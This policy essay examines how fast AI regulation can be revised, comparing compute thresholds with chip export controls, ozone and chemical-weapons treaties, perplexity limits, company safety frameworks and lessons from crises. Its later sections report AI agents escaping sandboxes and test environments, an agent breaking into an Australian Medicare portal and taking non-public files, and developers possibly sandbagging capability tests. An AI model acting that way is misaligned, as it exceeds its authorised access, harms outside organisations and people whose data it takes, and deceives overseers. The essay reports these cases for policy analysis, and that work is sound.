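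In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau was now limiting memory bandwidth, the feature that had made the H20 useful. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch.

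That rule took effect the day it was published. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau skip notice and comment, the procedure that would take up most of the roughly eighteen months needed to raise a threshold under the FRONTIER Act. American law therefore already gives the same department a very fast way to revise a technical limit.

Quick revision did not keep the limits closely matched to the technology. The H200 calculates exactly as fast as the H100, which the 2022 rule was meant to keep from China, and officials' later willingness to license it owes more to trade policy and pressure to sell than to technical progress. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of the Bureau had pressed staff to speed up approvals. One argument for selling is that Chinese customers who depend on American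 chips have less reason to buy local ones, but that has little to do with whether a TPP of 4,800 was the right limit.

Rules made quickly can also cause confusion later. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. But the rule had moved an older requirement, covering companies with headquarters in China, to a different section of the regulations. As Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains, the Bureau had to clarify a year later that this requirement still applied. In its guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Bureau told data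 centres that they could keep using chips they might have received without the proper licence.

The Commerce Department seems to have formally repealed the AI diffusion rule only in November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, reports the repeal, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a rule of 19 November that restored the earlier licence requirements. If that is right, the diffusion rule went unenforced for about eighteen of the twenty-two months it existed.

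The November rule was mainly meant to address remote access. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the change to "rapid advancement in cloud computing". But cloud computing was already a huge business in October 2022, so the gap existed from the start and took four years to close.

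Data centres now need a licence if they use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

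Chip controls cover a technology that changes as quickly as AI and involves many of the same companies, but chips are easier to regulate than models. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, Nvidia sells most of the chips that matter for AI, and nobody can download a copy of a chip.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the late 1990s. Scientists soon showed that these cuts were too small. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

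Both changes became binding without ratification. Under Article 2 of the Protocol, the parties can "adjust" the cuts for any chemical already on the list:

1. A proposal goes to all parties at least six months before their meeting, which takes place every year.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided that it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
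3. The change binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN formally notifies them.

The London adjustment entered into force a little over eight months after the meeting, and the Copenhagen one after about ten. In 2007 the parties used the same procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, by ten years.

Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but trap heat. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali to add HFCs. The amendment took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

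The Montreal Protocol had an agreed measure of harm, ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage done by a kilogram of a chemical with that done by a kilogram of CFC-11. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has a potential of 0.055, so 100 tonnes count as 5.5 tonnes of CFC-11. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and atmospheric measurements show whether the cuts are working. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had alternatives to sell.

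A given amount of CFC-12 does the same damage in 2026 as it did in 1987. The fissile material that nuclear inspectors count resembles CFC-12 in this respect. The parties to the Montreal Protocol mostly had to revise deadlines as they learned more. AI regulators have no equivalent of ozone-depleting potential, because the danger per FLOP is not fixed. Reasoning models and distillation are more like new chemicals, which even the Protocol was slow to add.

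### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 with three lists, or schedules, of poisons and the ingredients for making them. Governments have to declare their stocks and production of the listed chemicals, and inspectors check these declarations. The lists did not change for twenty-two years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals had a known gap. Soviet chemists had developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, one of the chemists, revealed the programme in 1992, before the Convention opened for signature, and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. No Novichok was on the lists when attackers used one against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Some officials had worried that listing the agents would advertise them, a reasonable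 concern that became weaker once the structures were in print.

The procedure itself is not especially slow. The head of the Convention's inspectorate has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and an executive council of 41 countries then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later. These periods total 420 days, or about fourteen months. If even one country objects, the matter goes to a full conference of the parties.

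In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals, and Russia made its own proposal. The convention's member states adopted versions of both in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. The treaty had opened for signature twenty-seven years earlier, and almost all of that time passed before anyone proposed a change.

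The new lists proved incomplete within weeks. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks, but the inspectorate found that the agent itself was not listed.

The attacks were still illegal. The Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. The ban therefore covered Novichoks from the start, whether or not they were listed. The lists determine only which chemicals governments must routinely declare and open to inspection, so a twenty-two-year-old list weakened enforcement but did not narrow the ban.

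### What made revision fast or slow?

| Regime | A quick change | A slow one |
|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Five new limits between July 1999 and January 2002 | Replacing MTOPS, more than ten years after a study criticised it |
| AI chips | New limits for the H200, in force on the day of publication | Covering remote access, four years after the first rule |
| Montreal Protocol | Earlier end dates for CFCs, in force eight to ten months after the decision | Adding HFCs, in force after 26 months and in the United States after six years |
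| Chemical Weapons Convention | Novichoks, about 20 months from proposal to force | The first change of any kind, after 22 years |

In the first three regimes, governments could change a number quickly but usually took much longer to change what it measured or covered. The 2023 chip revision is an exception. The Bureau dropped one of its two tests after a year, and it could do so because no statute named the test and no foreign partner had to agree beforehand. MTOPS was named in a statute, and foreign partners had to agree before it could be dropped. A legislature that writes "10^26 operations" into a statute therefore makes both the number and the unit harder to change, and judging by MTOPS, the unit may cause more trouble.

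The power to make binding changes without ratification clearly helped the Montreal Protocol, but it can't be enough on its own. The European Commission can also change its compute threshold through delegated acts, without a new law, and the threshold has not moved. A standing body isn't enough either, because the Chemical Weapons Convention had an inspectorate and a scientific advisory board throughout the years when its lists stayed the same. The Montreal Protocol differed in that its parties met every year, received a new expert assessment at least about every four years, and agreed on what they were trying to reduce. When the scientific findings got worse, they knew the limits had to be tightened. A similar assessment of a compute threshold might show that the number is wrong without settling whether to raise or lower it.

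The number of objectors matters less than what they want. The MTOPS limit rose quickly because powerful American computer makers wanted it to. DuPont could accept a ban on CFCs once it expected to profit from the replacements. No comparable industry would benefit from a lower compute threshold, so the computer precedent suggests that AI thresholds will be easy to raise and hard to lower, whatever the procedure allows.

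A general ban helps most when the list that accompanies it is out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban works because it is based on purpose, and a government that makes nerve agent to use on people plainly has a forbidden purpose. Most AI developers don't want to cause a catastrophe, so a general duty for them would have to be based on what they could foresee and prevent, as the EU's new ban on "nudification" systems already is.

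## What could replace or supplement a compute threshold?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. American states set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP to identify the most capable models, but on McCandlish's account that threshold misses many of them. A threshold that rose with the largest training run would miss even more. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for legal rules that rely on a proxy that doesn't work.

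Lawmakers could choose a different trigger. They could also write duties that still make sense when the trigger is somewhat wrong.

### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large developers rather than particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules extend to everything risky the company does, including how it guards its algorithmic secrets, vets its staff and uses unreleased models internally. American law already treats many banks and insurers this way, because their products change constantly. It regulates medicines one at a time, and drug development changes little from year to year.

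With this spending test, lawmakers don't have to decide whether all the computation a model uses to keep learning after release counts as training. They also don't have to decide whether the law covers a small model that uses a more efficient design invented by a covered model. The test also covers a developer that runs hundreds of small models together. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding in 2024, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in California's SB 1047.

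The dollar figure can still go out of date, though it should last somewhat longer than a compute figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need much less revision, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But the companies' budgets change faster than the list of companies does. Investment in the largest training run has grown about threefold a year, and a developer that spends $100 million and grows at that rate will pass $1 billion in about 25 months. A developer ten times below a compute threshold, whose compute grows fivefold a year, will pass it in about 17 months.

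A spending test would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, that only five to ten American firms build them, and that the law's main purpose for now is to inform the government about the risks. New abilities will probably appear at those firms first, but open-weight models match those abilities within months, after which a spending test no longer covers everyone who has them. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose the test as the only rule.

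The American frontier laws apply their fuller duties only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. A very rich company that kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would avoid those duties, however much it spent. Requiring either test instead of both would cover such a company, but it would also cover some large companies that are not especially advanced.

### Tested capabilities

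The EU's AI Act is concerned with models that match the most advanced ones, and it uses compute to guess which those are. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, describes how officials could test for this directly. A developer would run the model on several standard tests, combine the results into a single score and compare it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator.

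The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of test results on which models differ most. Using four tests and more than 30 models, Hobbhahn and colleagues get:

*Score* = 2.60*K* + 3.27*S* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*P* − 5.25

Each letter stands for the share of questions a model answers correctly: *K* on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), *S* on GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), *M* on the hardest level of MATH, and *P* on HumanEval (programming). The example uses GPT-4o as the reference model, which scores 0.99. A model with 75%, 55%, 60% and 90% on these tests, in that order, would score 1.66 and count as having high-impact capabilities, while one with 65%, 40%, 45% and 80% would score 0.37 and not count. To save money, the remaining tests can be skipped for a model that gets less than 65% on MMLU-Pro.

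Under this approach, the tests become outdated as models improve. A perfect model would score 4.90, and the formula stops distinguishing between models as they approach that maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues want officials to review the tests, the reference score and the instructions every six months, and to drop a test once the three best models score within one percentage point of its ceiling.

That criterion could easily be met too late. On MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to about 90% in 2025, when companies were giving up reporting it. But Understanding AI notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. If officials had taken 100% as the ceiling, they would have kept the test indefinitely. Hobbhahn and colleagues allow the regulator to lower the ceiling, but someone has to notice that it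 is too high. GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight in the formula, may already be near its real ceiling. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* puts all frontier models between 91% and 95% on it.

A developer might also deliberately make its model do badly on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that companies advertise their results on these tests, so a poor score would lose them customers. The researchers would ban training on the test questions, and if the regulator got a better result than the developer with the same method, the regulator's result would be used. They concede that cheating is easier on tests of AI agents, where scores depend heavily on the tools the developer supplies.

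A harder problem, raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under regulation. A compulsory list of tests deals with this fairly well, at least for the abilities on the list. But it still gives no early notice, so a capability test is better suited to correcting a compute threshold than to replacing it.

General ability is also an imperfect measure of danger. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model behind the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and proposes a second trigger based on tests for specific harms. Such tests are fairly mature for cybersecurity and at an early stage for manipulation. To limit costs, Vanschoren would reserve the most rigorous tests for models that are above some level of capability or are meant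 for high-risk fields. This would exempt from those tests many of the weaker models that the second trigger is meant to catch.

### Number of users

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is, such as the harm from a slight bias in a model that advises millions of people. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, whether through a chatbot or another company's software. Providers above a reporting threshold would send officials their user figures, and officials would set the level of reach that triggers further duties.

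A threshold based on reach counts users, so it isn't affected by distillation and inference compute, which cause trouble for compute thresholds. However, the meaning of "directly interact" is unclear. One person can direct a thousand AI agents, and those agents may deal with people who never chose to use the model. A fixed user threshold would also cover more models as AI spreads.

Reach, or the number of users a model has, is close to useless as a measure of the most severe risks, since a cyberattack needs only one user. Claude Mythos Preview had few users because Anthropic considered it dangerous. Nobody can reliably count the users of downloaded weights, either. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues propose reach as a complement to tests of capability, safety and compute, and it seems sound in that role. It would suit duties on bias or reliability much better than duties on weapons.

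### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI put forward perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which AI researchers have used for years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use it to compare models. He wants laboratories to agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November, calling perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

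A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take text that it has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

*L* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity itself is *e*^*L*. Suppose that a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5:

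*L* = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 ≈ 0.92

The perplexity is about 2.5, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the middle token a probability of 0.5 as well, *L* would fall to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

That small change covers most of the recent history of AI. According to OpenAI's figures, listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

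Perplexity falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods, so a regulator who used it instead of training compute would not have to guess how fast methods are improving. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

The relationship between perplexity and ability can still change. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived in between, and a limit on perplexity would hardly have detected them. The test text also needs replacing occasionally, because a model that has trained on it will seem better than it is.

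Loss per token is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their averages are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model then appears to have entered Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular distortion.

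Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but found three faults with it as the basis for a limit. His most obvious objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table uses Anthropic's scores for the general capability of OpenAI's models, as reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

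| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A tightening limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

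The objections are good, even though Anthropic has a commercial reason to dislike a measure that could make its models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch crude tricks like this, but are less sure about subtle ones, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

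They also worry that while a limit holds, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in larger models, so progress could jump if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still support the proposal because it would gain some time and a first standard could grow to cover other kinds of training. Kaplan wants the standard to be broader from the start and also track what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

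That is probably the better design, though each addition brings back the difficulties of capability tests. OpenAI's proposal is still some way from being a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### Duties that need less revision

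The law can require a company to follow its own published safety framework, a document that explains which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them. The American state laws work largely this way. Legislators don't need to name particular tests, so the law can stay the same while the company updates its framework. The weakness is that the company also decides how demanding the framework is. When the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation set out its conditions for a federal law in the summer of 2026, it complained that no law or proposal required a developer's practices to deal adequately with the risks. Defenders of disclosure can answer that outsiders can at least compare published frameworks, and that a legislature can later add minimum standards, as the FRONTIER Act would.

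The most important promises in these frameworks are "if-then" commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance a model ability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. If tests find that ability, the company must have the safeguards in place. In one test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much more often the helped group succeeds.

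An if-then commitment is triggered by test results instead of model size, so better training methods don't undermine it. But the tests need replacing over time, and a company may find that it can't do what it promised. Test results are also seldom clear-cut, and a company about to release a product has a strong incentive to read an ambiguous result as a pass. The usual remedy is to have outside reviewers assess the results.

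The main difficulty with incident reports is defining an incident. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated. A law that counted only injuries and financial losses could miss a case like that, and a list of known failures would miss new kinds. A broad definition that includes any loss of control over a model should last longer. Companies may still avoid reporting incidents, since a report can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Protecting employees who speak up helps, and Anthropic, for one, has a policy against retaliation.

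Liability needs the least revision. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the state could have sued those that failed. What counts as reasonable care changes as safety practice improves, without new legislation. But a court can act only after the harm, and few companies could pay for a catastrophe. The threat of a lawsuit does affect what companies do beforehand, and a court could judge them against a published framework. Liability can therefore usefully support the other duties, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

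### Licensed private verifiers

Governments struggle to hire people who can test frontier models. The EU's evaluation unit, for example, has only 36 people. Governments could instead license private organisations to check the models. The government would set the goals and periodically review the licences, while these verifiers would choose their own methods. In a voluntary version, developers who accept a verifier's standards would receive some protection from lawsuits.

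Licensed verifiers can replace an outdated test in weeks because they don't have to go through rulemaking. However, officials may keep licensing a verifier whose methods no longer work. A more familiar danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier, leading verifiers to compete by requiring less. A government can revoke licences, but it needs some expertise of its own to know when it should.

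Developers could not choose their verifier if they all had to join a single industry body. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules, and could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Cato Institute cites FINRA as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry and draws on the industry's expertise.

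Critics expect the industry to capture a self-regulatory body for AI. Lawfare proposes designing the body's governance, and its relationship with the supervising agency, so that the body and the agency check each other. That may be harder for AI than for finance. FINRA oversees thousands of firms with different interests, while a body for frontier AI would have perhaps ten members, and two or three of them would know far more than anyone supervising them.

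Verifiers also need access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation. One of them, according to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Access is not enough if the company can then redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, so a law on verifiers would also need to specify who decides what they may publish.

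### Are rules that are easy to change also easy to weaken?

Company safety frameworks are a good test of this because a company can rewrite its own at any time. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

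Three revisions had followed by May 2025. The last one narrowed the security standard that Anthropic was about to apply to its strongest model, removing the requirement to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard eight days later.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Firstpost, the company attributed this to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* presents the critics' view that Anthropic broke its word and that no laboratory's promises should count for much afterwards.

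The same version was stricter in other ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced published risk reports, outside review of them and a roadmap of safety goals, and separated what Anthropic would do from what it recommended for the whole industry. One roadmap goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could get past the company's own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026.

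Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July, so five versions took effect within twenty weeks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to redactions and the review process. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each version, so outsiders can check whether a change tightened or loosened the policy.

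The other two leading companies have also loosened some commitments and tightened others. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tracks, and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending some safety reviews to models used only inside the company. But in 2026, ARI concluded that all three companies had "walked back or worked around" their commitments over the previous two years.

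So the companies did weaken rules that were easy to change, and the pattern at Anthropic is fairly clear. It gave up the promise that could have burdened it most and added less burdensome duties to report and disclose. Those duties are still worth having because they make the next retreat easier to see.

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI said its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Neither company was legally required to stop. But Anthropic's pause is narrower than its old pledge, which covered training as well as release. In early December the company disclosed the scores of three unreleased models, the newest of which was well ahead of Claude Fable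 5.2. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes.

A slow procedure gives only limited protection, as the EU's postponed high-risk rules and the US limit on computer exports showed. In both cases, influential people wanted looser rules and nobody with the power to refuse did so. Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because competitors had made no such promise. A law binding every company would have removed that reason.

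Lawmakers could also let a company tighten its framework at once but require approval from a verifier or an agency, or at least a waiting period, before the company loosens it. California has a weaker rule, which requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days.

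## Can governments still learn from crises when the technology keeps changing?

Governments often tighten rules after a scare. The IAEA's members agreed to give inspectors wider access after the discoveries in Iraq, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention listed Novichoks after the Salisbury attack. This history supports a hopeful argument about AI:

1. Governments built much of nuclear arms control in response to frightening events.
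2. What they learned from those events stayed true long enough for them to write it into rules and benefit from the rules.
3. AI will also cause frightening events that fall well short of catastrophe.
4. The lessons of those events will also stay true for long enough.
5. Governments can therefore learn to control AI as they learned to control nuclear weapons.

AI agents broke into computers at several outside organisations in the summer of 2026, so the third premise already looks sound. The speed of AI development mainly threatens the fourth premise.

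### The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements of 1963

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two countries came close to nuclear war before Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. The leaders had no direct way to talk, and one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full.

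Two agreements followed within a year. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which began working on 30 August. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and which took effect on 10 October.

Both agreements are still useful. Engineers moved the hotline to satellites in the 1970s and later added fax and email, but leaders close to war still need to reach each other quickly. The test ban remains in force, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere would still spread fallout.

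However, neither idea came from the crisis. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, opened formal talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The talks stalled over underground tests, which could look like earthquakes from a distance. The Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the other two wanted. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis, the United States and Britain offered a draft treaty that did not cover underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The 1963 treaty has the same basic design. American disarmament proposals of April 1962 also included a forerunner of the hotline.

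Governments signed the treaty nine months after the crisis ended, but four years and nine months after formal talks began. The crisis made leaders willing to adopt a rule that diplomats had nearly finished, which is much easier than writing one from scratch.

The agreements were also modest. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and went on developing warheads, including those for the multiple-warhead missiles that SALT I failed to limit. The hotline didn't limit any weapons.

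### How long does a lesson have to last?

The objection to the hopeful argument is that a lesson is useful only if it stays true for longer than it takes to turn into a rule. Suppose that a lesson stays true for *V* years after the event that taught it, and that a rule based on it takes effect *L* years after the event. The rule then does useful work for:

*V* − *L* years

For the hotline, *L* was ten months and *V* is at least sixty-three years. If *V* is shorter than *L*, the rule is already out of date when it takes effect.

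METR's first set of test tasks lasted less than a year, so a law that took eighteen months to make it compulsory would have come about six months too late. In June 2026, government cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) similarly warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months (iTnews, *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*).

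One event can teach several lessons, though, and they need not expire together.

### OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models and that it had asked to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

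OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency dealt with the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

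The Australian government had made the Medicare portal breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator and for binding standards that would require companies to report incidents to the government quickly (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The legislation is due in 2027, so Australia has no binding rule yet.

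The announcement of a plan came 144 days after the breach. OpenAI's email came after 83 days, the news took another nine to reach the top of government, and ministers took 52 more to settle on a response. If Parliament passes the law during 2027, *L* will be between six and eighteen months. That is not much slower than in 1963, even though the Australians had no draft from years of earlier talks to work from.

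AI developers kept releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by about the start of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the tasks that the best models could complete became a little over twice as long between the breach and Albanese's announcement. By the end of 2027 they would be about 24 times as long as at the time of the breach.

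Only some lessons from a crisis stay useful as the technology changes. The portal had a flaw that let someone without an account run commands on the server, and knowing this is no longer useful once Services Australia has fixed the flaw. The breach also showed what one agent could do in June 2026, which is of little use for judging the agents of 2027. But a government will still need to hear promptly when a company's agent has broken into its computers, however capable the agent is.

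### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU already had a law in place when two AI developers reported that their models had attacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. European Commission officials responded on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports.

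Two days later the Commission gained its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It used that power the same month to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, which Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes as the EU's first step to enforce the Act. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thinks this was the first public mention of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

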